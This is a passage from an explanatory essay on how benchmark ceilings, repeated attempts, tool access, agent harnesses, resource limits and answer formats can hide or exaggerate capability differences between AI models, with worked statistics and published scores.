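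Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, badly understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, a model solves 30 of 30 items and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true success rate were certain to be 100%. Yet a model with a true success rate of 90.5% would solve all 30 items one time in twenty.

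Testers can often gain precision at no cost by comparing two models item by item, provided that both took the same items. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. Models tend to find the same items hard, and taking the difference on each item removes that shared variation. Suppose an older model solves 475 of 500 items and a newer one solves 485, with these overlaps:

| | Older model solves | Older model fails |
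|---|---|---|
| Newer model solves | 470 | 15 |
| Newer model fails | 5 | 10 |

Using the totals alone, the 2.0-point gap between the models is not significant, because its standard error is 1.2 points. Comparing the models item by item reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, which makes the gap significant. This paired comparison depends only on the 20 items on which the models differ, which split 15 to 5. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

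The same totals could also come from a split of 25 to 15, in which case the gap would not be significant even in a paired test. A reader who has only the two scores cannot tell which case applies.

Item-level results can also reveal different strengths in two models that each score 97%, since they may fail on entirely different items. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the two-parameter model cannot represent this well, because it always predicts a higher chance of success for the model with higher overall ability, whatever the item. The paper therefore places models and items in a shared space and adds the distance between them to the equation, so that a model can do unusually well or badly on particular items.

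Before running a test, a tester can calculate the smallest gap it is likely to detect. In Miller's example, about 730 independent questions are enough to detect a three-point gap with 80% power at the 5% level. Miller gives about 969 because he uses a paired variance of 1/9, but his assumptions imply 1/12. With the corrected variance, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test reduces the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller's figures are 13.2 and 7.5.

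These examples assume average scores around 50%. Near the ceiling, a test can detect smaller point gaps, but the gaps between models shrink faster than the smallest gap the test can detect. A test with 198 of the easy items described earlier would detect the 2.9-point gap only 38% of the time.

### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Suppose two models each solve 194 of 200 items, or 97%. The observed gap is zero, but without item-level results, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to +3.3 percentage points. A developer can truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a three-point gap in either direction. With fewer items, a finding of no significant difference would have been even more likely.

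To show equivalence, a tester first states a margin, the largest gap she would treat as unimportant, and then shows that the true gap probably lies within it. The usual method is to test the gap against each end of the margin separately, which at the 5% level amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For the two models at 97%, that interval is ±2.8 points, so they would pass with a margin of three points but fail with a margin of one.

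Near the ceiling, even a successful equivalence test can mislead if its margin is set in percentage points. The models with abilities 2 and 3 had expected scores of 95.3% and 98.2% on the easy items. With a margin of three points, they would count as equivalent, although they were 24.5 points apart on the matched items.

A tester can avoid this problem by setting the margin on the ability scale. Suppose both models have ability 2.5, which gives a score of 97.1% on the easy items, and the tester wants to show that their abilities are within half a unit of each other. With 80% power, she needs to give each model roughly 2,400 easy items or about 270 items of difficulty 2.5.

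To argue that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, a developer needs evidence that the new model is not stronger by more than a stated margin. The tester therefore has to check only whether the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain is below that margin. A short, easy test weakens the developer's case under this standard, because it gives a wide interval that will extend beyond the margin. If the developer relied on the absence of a significant difference instead, the same test would help its case, since it would probably miss a real gain.

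### Points, failure rates and odds

The apparent size of a gain also depends on the scale. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists scores for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Gain in points | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| Failure rate | 11.4% to 4.5% (down 61%) | 30.8% to 19.7% (down 36%) |
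| Odds of success | 7.8 to 21.2 (2.7 times) | 2.2 to 4.1 (1.8 times) |

The odds are the number of successes per failure, or P/(1 − P), where P is the success rate. The gain is larger on Pro when measured in points, but larger on Verified when measured in odds or as a relative cut in failures.

One point represents a larger change in odds near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. In item response theory, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals a(ability − difficulty), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor at every difficulty. For the two invented models, the step from ability 2 to ability 3 multiplies the odds by 2.7 on both tests, but it adds only 2.9 points on the easier test and 24.5 on the harder one. The gain in points is small on the easier test because scores cannot pass 100%.

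The factor also depends on the items' discrimination, which may differ between the two benchmarks, and real benchmarks mix items of many difficulties. Mythos 5 therefore did not necessarily improve more at the kind of work in Verified.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two gains. Anthropic reports averages over five trials without error bars. A cautious estimate treats each score as one attempt at independent tasks, 500 in Verified and the 731 public ones in Pro. The 95% interval for the odds factor is then 1.6 to 4.5 on Verified and 1.4 to 2.3 on Pro. Each gain in percentage points is at least four standard errors above zero. But the difference between the gains is not significant in either percentage points or odds, so the scores do not establish which benchmark Mythos 5 improved on more.

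Faulty items make odds near a ceiling even less reliable. Suppose a few items in each benchmark are impossible and both models fail them. The odds on the remaining items are as follows.

| Impossible items | Odds factor, Verified | Odds factor, Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 4% | 16 | 2.0 |

If 4% of the items are impossible, the solvable items that Mythos 5 fails make up only 0.5% of the full Verified set. Its odds of success are the share it solves divided by this small share, so a handful of items determines the result. The gain in percentage points barely changes, from 6.9 on the full set to 7.2 on the valid items.

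OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 82 of the 500 items. Mythos 5 failed about 22 items per trial, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones. It solved about 35 more items than Opus 4.8, and all 35 could be among the 82 faulty ones. Results for each item would show whether the gain came from sound items.

An extended form of the theory allows for both faulty items and lucky guesses. Zhou and colleagues give each item a feasibility, the highest success rate a very strong model can reach, and a guessing rate, the lowest rate a weak model can fall to. The curve then rises from the guessing rate to the feasibility instead of from 0% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues found relatively low feasibility in GPQA Diamond and in TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. They attribute the low feasibility to vague or underspecified questions,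 but an item can also look infeasible because none of the 12 models was good enough to solve it.

Even with perfect items, the ability scale is partly a convention. Its distances depend on the shape of the logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve could fit the same scores but stretch the region near the ceiling differently. We can therefore be more confident about which of two models is more able than about whether one gain was twice as large as another. The failure rate is easier to interpret for many practical purposes, because a user who must repair each failed task cares how many there are.

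### When the models really are equal

Two models sometimes get similar scores because they share weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. They scored 95% and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Their shared weights are a reason to accept that their underlying ability is equal, but their similar scores alone are not.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not always bad, because on a valid benchmark it can mean that models have solved the task. Suppose a library only needs software to sort loan requests into five categories, and two models both do this almost without error. A harder test of language understanding would not help the library choose between them.

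Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the number of tasks and how much harm each failure does. Scores of 95.3% and 98.2% mean about 470 and 180 failures in 10,000 tasks. The difference may save only a little time for someone who checks every result, but it may decide which model to use if nobody checks the results and each failure results in a wrong payment.

To show that two models are equal in an ability, a tester would need items close to their level and a confidence interval for the difference in scores that falls within a margin stated in advance. The tester should also compare results item by item, since equal totals can hide different strengths, and repeat the comparison on another test of the same ability. It also helps to check whether the items that either model failed are faulty. If all of them are, both models have mastered the material tested, though one may still be better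 at harder work.

Showing that a gain has no practical value requires evidence from use. A company could assign its ordinary tasks to the two models at random and compare the errors that reach customers, the hours staff spend on corrections and the cost of the worst failures. The trial would need to be long to catch rare but expensive failures, because a few hundred tasks may include none.

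## How test conditions make different models score alike

Two models of different ability can get the same score on a sound benchmark because of how the tester runs it. Generous conditions, such as many attempts or powerful tools, can allow both models to reach the maximum score. Tight conditions, such as a short time limit, can stop the stronger model before it finishes tasks that the weaker one could not do even with more time. Testing both models under identical conditions therefore does not guarantee that their scores will reflect the difference in ability.

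### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows the results of this formula for an older model with a 50% chance of solving each benchmark item and a newer model with an 80% chance.

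| Attempts (k) | Older model, p = 0.5 | Newer model, p = 0.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 30.0 points |
| 2 | 75.0% | 96.0% | 21.0 points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 11.7 points |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.97% | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 99.90% | 99.99999% | 0.1 points |

With one attempt per item, a tester needs about 36 items per model to detect the gap between the older and newer models with 80% power at the 5% significance level, but with ten attempts, about 8,000. The newer model's relative advantage grows with ten attempts, since it fails all ten on about one item in ten million, compared with one in 1,024 for the older model. However, a benchmark of ordinary length has too few items to show this.

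On hard items, extra attempts widen the gap between models instead of narrowing it. If one model solves an item 2% of the time and another 5%, they are three percentage points apart with one attempt and 22 points apart with ten (18% against 40%). The number of attempts therefore determines how hard items must be to separate models best, and a developer who chooses that number after seeing the results can make a gap look large or small.

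Developers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is consistently too low, as Chen and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They instead make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

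pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model succeeds once in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so the pass@2 estimate is 50%. The simpler method gives 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

Both calculations require the attempts to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that break this rule by counting a single program's test cases as separate attempts. Attempts are also not independent if the model reads the error message from its first try before making a second.

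When a test allows several attempts, a score near the ceiling can hide a wide range of single-attempt success rates. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does from its compiled form. If the attempts were independent, Astra's single-attempt rate could be from 70% (if all items were equally hard) to 99% (if it always failed a few items and always solved the rest). A successor with a single-attempt rate of 95% could therefore be much better than Astra or worse.

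*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, on the grounds that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck and makes the metric less useful for telling models apart. The risk from lucky guesses depends on the answer format. At least one of ten blind guesses will be correct 94% of the time on a question with four options, but only 1% of the time when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. No fixed range can suit every benchmark. For example, the two models in the table are almost indistinguishable at k = 10, well inside the recommended limits.

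### Items that no number of attempts solves

The table assumes that every item is equally hard for a given model. Real items vary in difficulty, and a model may never solve some of them, so scores usually rise with k much more slowly than the formula predicts from the average success rate.

Epoch AI measured this with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The last column shows the formula's prediction if GPT-5 had a 29% chance of solving each problem.

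| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share | Predicted with identical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | Over 99.9% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the previous doubling, and Epoch AI estimated that the curve would level off below 50%. To check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of the problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none. If GPT-5 had had a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, the probability of failing all 1,000 attempts would have been below one in 20,000.

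The experiment cannot distinguish an impossible problem from one that the model would solve very rarely. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of one complete solution, although the problem is arguably within its ability. Some of the unsolved problems were probably impossible as written, given the errors that Epoch AI later found in FrontierMath.

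Office tasks can vary just as much in difficulty. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks from the audit of a company's accounts, running each task eight times. The best model passed 69% of its attempts and passed 44% of the tasks all eight times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 5% of them all eight times.

Allowing repeated attempts at each item can make two models' scores converge well below 100%. Suppose both models can solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 items and neither can solve the other 40. On the items they can solve, the older model succeeds half the time and the newer one 80% of the time. With one attempt, they score 30% and 48%. With ten, both score about 60%, and a reader who sees that 40 points remain may conclude that progress has stopped. If the newer model could also solve ten of the harder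 items half the time, its ten-attempt score would be about 70%. Extra attempts therefore hide gains in reliability but still show when a model can solve new items.

Epoch AI also reported that GPT-5 scored above 67% on competition problems of upper-medium difficulty. Epoch AI attributed the remaining failures to unreliability, because GPT-5 solved every problem at least once in four samples. A successor that solved them all on the first try would be much more useful, but if one success in four attempts counted as a solve, both models would score 100%.

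Researchers disagree about whether pass@k can also forecast the performance of later models. Epoch AI argues that a later model is more likely to solve a problem reliably if today's model can solve it at all. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after further training. The two positions are compatible if pass@k is used to identify problems that later models are more likely to solve reliably, not to predict the next model's score.

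### Tool access

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the 2025 exam scores of GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 without tools. OpenAI's launch announcement for o3 (2025) gives that model's score when it could write and run Python programs, and *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 under the same condition.

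| | o3 | GPT-5 | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 88.9% | 94.6% | 5.7 points | 7.1 points |
| With Python | 98.4% | 99.6% | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |

Python helps on this exam because a short program can check every case in many counting and number problems, while a contestant working by hand needs an insight to avoid checking them all. Both models can write such a program, so their scores differ less when they can use Python. With Python, o3 missed about half a problem per run on average, so its successor could gain at most 1.6 points.

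The exam is too short for these scores to prove that GPT-5 was better in either condition. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and neither gap is larger than its standard error in the table, which treats each score as a single attempt at independent problems. The decimals in OpenAI's scores imply that it averaged several runs, but averaging removes only part of the noise. Measured by failure rate, GPT-5's improvement over o3 looks larger with Python than without tools. It halved o3's failure rate without tools and cut it to a quarter with Python, though the Python figure depends on a difference of less than half a problem.

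OpenAI wrote that access to a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the AIME, and a footnote to its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) warns readers not to compare scores with tools directly to scores without them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* argues that xAI, the developer of Grok, should not have reported scores with Python at all, because contestants are meant to take the exam by hand. That objection is persuasive if the score is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, but weaker for someone choosing a model to use at work, where Python is normally available. Even they learn little from the scores with Python, because both models are so close to the maximum score.

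Harder problems can preserve a gap between models even when both can use Python. On FrontierMath with Python, GPT-5 scored 26.3% and o3 scored 15.8%, a gap of 10.5 points. A program that checks cases still leaves most of the work in those problems to the model.

The order of models can also become arbitrary when scores approach 100%. OpenAI tested two models whose weights it had published, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On AIME 2025 with Python, the smaller model scored 98.7% and the larger 97.9%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond without tools, the larger model led by 80.1% to 71.5%. The tests differ in subject as well as tools, so the reversal can't be attributed to Python alone. But the smaller model's lead on the AIME is only about a quarter of a problem, too little to justify preferring it.

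Tools can also create differences in ability that total scores don't show. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search, solved an average of 27% of the FrontierMath problems per run, close to GPT-5's 29%. But across 16 runs, it solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved, including GPT-5 in its 32 runs. Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason, since some of the problems require adapting obscure published results.

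### Hints and supplied starting points

A hint hides the difference between two models when it supplies the step where they differ. In the example of the faulty library program, the older model passed 20% of runs without help and its successor passed 40%. The older model passed 60% when the tester named the function where the crash began.

Suppose the older model finds the faulty function in a third of runs, its successor finds it in two thirds, and both repair it in 60% of the runs where they find it. Multiplying the two rates gives the scores of 20% and 40%. With the hint, neither model has to search, so both score 60%, even though the successor is twice as likely to find the fault on its own.

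If the successor were better at the repair instead, the hint would make its advantage easier to see. Suppose it finds the function as rarely as the older model but always repairs it once found. Without the hint, the successor scores 33% and the older model 20%, a gap of 13 points. With the hint, they score 100% and 60%, a gap of 40 points. Whether a hint hides or reveals a gain depends on which step improved, and testers often do not know that in advance.

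Many benchmarks give the model a starting point. In FinancialAuditBench, the model receives an audit plan, a list of assessed risks and a spreadsheet template that specifies which procedures to perform. Huang and colleagues designed the tasks this way to model the work of junior auditors, who receive the same material. The tasks therefore don't test whether a model can plan an audit by itself, and a model that can might score the same as one that only follows the template well.

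Instructions about how to work can have a similar effect. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, it added a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. OpenAI reports that the same prompt did not help o3, which makes the comparison between GPT-5 (74.9%) and o3 (69.1%) fairer. But without a score for GPT-5 under the plain prompt, readers cannot tell how much of the 5.8-point gain depends on the added instructions.

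### One model, two harnesses

In long tasks, the harness, or agent software, can matter more than any of these conditions because it determines what information the model keeps from one step to the next. Epoch AI therefore reports results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer, for combinations of a model and a harness.

In September 2026, the foundation ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then finish the levels. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

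On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which replaces an overly long conversation with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months earlier, describes how the official harness affected an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

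ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from all developers through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built. It ran Astra on both at six effort settings.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
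| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Across effort settings, the scores span 45 points on the Standard harness and three on the Provider Adapter. Turning down the effort is a rough way to make a weaker version of the same model, so the three-point range suggests that a real difference between models would barely show up on the Provider Adapter. A successor to Astra could gain up to 37 points on the Standard harness but only 0.1 on the Provider Adapter, where the order of the settings is already unreliable, with "high" scoring above "max".

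The scoring also appears to give little or no credit for being more efficient than people. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but its score was still 98.6%. A successor that used half as many actions as Astra would therefore get practically the same score.

In the left-hand column, Astra scored almost 18 points higher with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model that does not reason in private writes its plans in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, scores under this harness partly depend on where a model writes its plans.

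Results from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, suggest that a generous harness can also erase a large difference between developers' models. On the official harness, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16%, less than half of Astra's 62.7%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95%, matching Astra's best result, with a harness that let it search a log of the game and write its own programs. This evidence is weaker than ARC Prize's because Strands Agents was testing its own product, and its 25 games were apparently the public ones, on which Sol had also scored higher than on the hidden set. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts during the games, so the score reflects both the model and its tools.

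Comparing scores from the two harnesses produces the opposite error, an exaggerated gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of Astra's launch, including the outlet's own, compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That gain is still very large, but it is 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

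OpenAI recommends testing models with retained reasoning and compaction because its products use both, which is a good argument if the goal is to learn how the product will perform. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every developer the same interface and that a truly general system should be able to manage with it. The same interface can still put some models at a disadvantage. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning, so the Standard harness may understate how far such a model has advanced.

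### Time and memory limits

A time limit lowers a stronger model's score if it can solve hard tasks but needs longer than the tester allows. The stronger and weaker models then both fail those tasks, and their scores can differ only on the easier ones.

Test conditions may have hidden part of the lead that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the model's system card, reports a score of 82% under the standard conditions and 92.1% with corrected tasks and a four-hour limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% in the standard comparison and 75.3% in the relaxed one, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from 7 points to 17. The new conditions can explain all of that growth only if both GPT-5.4 scores came from the same agent software.

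The extra ten points cannot all be attributed to the longer time limit, because Anthropic changed the tasks at the same time. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released corrected versions. The corrections raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, enough to explain Mythos Preview's whole gain, but hardly changed the agents' ranking. To isolate the effect of time, a tester would have to run the corrected tasks under both time limits.

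Terminal-Bench later set an eight-hour limit for every task in version 4.0, and its maintainers report that the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. To choose the time, processor and memory settings, they first ran the tasks with a large surplus of each, then looked for a reasonable level that did not affect the scores.

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware resource settings, keeping the harness and tasks the same. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The model scored six points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting.

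The gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the additional memory mainly prevented crashes. Failures of the test environment fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was within chance, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points while environment failures fell by only 1.6 points. The model could now use memory-heavy approaches, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

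In the task `bn-fit-modify`, which requires fitting a statistical network to data, some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A successor that installs the packages could therefore tie with its predecessor or fall behind it on a machine with little memory, but beat it on a machine with more.

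Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction in other Claude models, but its size varied. This variation matters for comparisons because a limit that lowered every model's score by the same number of points would leave the gaps between them unchanged. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times, quintupling the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched the hardware.

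### Token budgets, effort and safeguards

If the token budget is too small, an attempt ends before the model has finished reasoning. In Epoch AI's usual setup, GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath and exceeded the 100,000-token budget on 3% of the problems. With ten times the budget, it scored 29% and never reached the limit. Solving every interrupted problem would have added only three points, so the larger budget cannot explain the whole rise. The rest was presumably variation between runs.

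The same limit can affect two models differently. In a footnote to the launch announcement for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI notes that allowing up to 256,000 tokens of context on SWE-bench raised o4-mini's solve rate by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes reached the output length limit. The benchmark's maintainers had not turned on a setting that might have helped.

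A very large token budget can also hide progress by letting a less efficient model catch up. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than its predecessor Opus 4.6 (86.9% versus 83.7%), but it used 226,000 tokens per task while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. A budget of 300,000 tokens per task would probably have widened the gap, because Opus 4.6 would have had to stop early on many tasks.

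A lower effort setting can reduce a model's score even when the test sets no fixed limit, because the model does less work. On the Standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. A tester who had run only the low setting would have placed it behind Opus 5, which scored 30.16%. The effect is smaller on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI measured 27% for GPT-5 at high effort and 25% at medium. Testers also sometimes run the wrong setting by mistake. Epoch AI intended to do its 32 runs at high effort, but a software bug caused them all to run at medium.

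Safeguards can also hide a gap between models when the tester counts blocked tasks as failures. If both models' safeguards block the same fifth of the tasks, neither model can score above 80%, and the gap between their total scores is a fifth smaller than the gap on the remaining tasks. More often, the newer model has stricter safeguards because it is more capable. If it could solve 90% of both the blocked and the unblocked tasks, but its safeguards block a fifth of the total, it scores 72%, the same as an older model that has no such safeguards and solves 72% of the tasks.

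Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because models refused them. Refusals and outputs that exceed the token limit account for many of the remaining errors. If a safety assessor has no results from a run with the safeguards off, they need at least a separate count of the tasks that were blocked.

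## How changing the test format reveals differences

A tester who suspects that a ceiling is hiding a difference between two models can make the test more demanding by removing the answer options, choosing harder items, requiring success on every attempt, or joining short tasks into long ones. These changes usually lower scores, but they reveal the difference only if the weaker model's score falls more than the stronger one's. Each change can also alter what the test measures, and a careless choice of hard items can produce a large gap between two identical models.

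### Open answers instead of multiple choice

On a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer still guesses correctly a quarter of the time. If it knows the answer to a share q of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is

score = q + (1 − q)/4

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, two models that know 80% and 90% of the answers and guess the rest will score 85% and 92.5% on average, so guessing shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 7.5. If both models can always rule out two wrong options, they will average 90% and 95%, and the gap shrinks to 5 points.

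Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and they apparently differ from the right answers in ways a model can learn. This shows that the shortcuts exist, but a model that sees the question may not use them.

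The same team then removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Each tested model wrote its own answer, and a second model checked whether it matched the reference answer. The best grading models agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested reached only 60%. Several small commercial models tuned for conversation rose in the ranking, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply on GPQA Diamond.

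*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) repeats the comparison on GPQA Diamond with newer models. The table's last column shows how much of each drop blind guessing would explain.

| | Multiple choice | Open answers | Drop | Explained by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 11 points |
| Best model | 91% | 77% | 14 points | 3 points |

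Guessing could account for most of the average drop but little of the best model's drop. The best model may have gained more from eliminating options or recognizing an answer it could not have produced. Some of the drop could also come from flaws in the open version. Chandak and colleagues kept only 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions for their comparison, because the others were too vague without the options or had more than one correct answer. Chen does not report filtering the questions in this way.

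The grading rule also affects how many questions every model fails. Chen had five language models judge each answer and counted it as correct if most of them accepted it. Under that rule, all 18 models in the open test failed the same 10 of 79 questions. The number rose to 19 when all five judges had to accept an answer and fell to 3 when one was enough.

Removing the answer options lowered the best model's score, leaving room for improvement, but barely changed its lead over the average, which went from 25 points to 26. In other studies, the effect of the format varied widely between models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same calculation problems with and without answer options. Without the options, models had to write a program to compute the answer, and their scores fell by 12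 to 39 points, even after correcting for guessing and accepting any result within 20% of the right one. Errors in the original answer key account for part of that range. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the two formats on questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scores differed by 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Anthropic's Opus, so two models with those differences could tie in one format and be 30 points apart in the other.

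Akhtar and colleagues found that open-ended benchmarks saturate no more slowly than closed ones. This seems to conflict with the results above, but they compared benchmarks with different questions. Harder questions can offset the effect of guessing on a multiple-choice test, and an open-ended test can still be easy. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) favors open-ended tests but has the same weakness. Its open-ended set spread nine models' scores 1.37 times as widely as its multiple-choice set, but the two sets also differed in their questions and scoring.

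Removing the answer options also lowers scores only once, while models keep improving. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, an open-ended benchmark, rose by about seven points a month. At that pace, models would make up a 15-point drop in about two months.

### Harder items

A tester can keep the answer format but choose harder items, closer to the level of the strongest models. Three pairs of tests in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much this can change a comparison with Opus 4.8.

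| Test | Opus 4.8 | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.3% | 99.96% (Mythos 5) | 0.7 points |
| GraphWalks Parents, 1 million tokens | 83.3% | 97.5% (Mythos 5) | 14.2 points |
| USAMO 2026 | 96.7% | 99.8% (Mythos 5) | 3.1 points |
| RiemannBench | 34.0% | 55.0% (Mythos 5) | 21.0 points |
| FrontierCode Main | 34.3% | 46.3% (Fable 5) | 12.0 points |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 13.4% | 29.3% (Fable 5) | 15.9 points |

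GraphWalks is the clearest case of near-perfect scores hiding a gap between models. In its Parents task, the model reads a long description of a network and must name every node that links directly to a given one. Both models are almost perfect with 256,000 tokens of text, but with a million, Opus 4.8 falls behind by 14 points. Although the question is the same, the longer version depends more on keeping track of a very long text, so the gap matters little to someone who only works with short documents.

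The mathematics tests differ in more than difficulty. The USAMO is an olympiad for high school students with six problems that require proofs, while RiemannBench has 25 research-level problems with short final answers. RiemannBench is also very small, so its scores are noisy. If each score came from a single attempt at independent problems, the standard error of the 21-point gap would be about 14 points. Anthropic averaged four attempts per problem, which removes only part of that noise. Without results for each problem, the gap is only suggestive.

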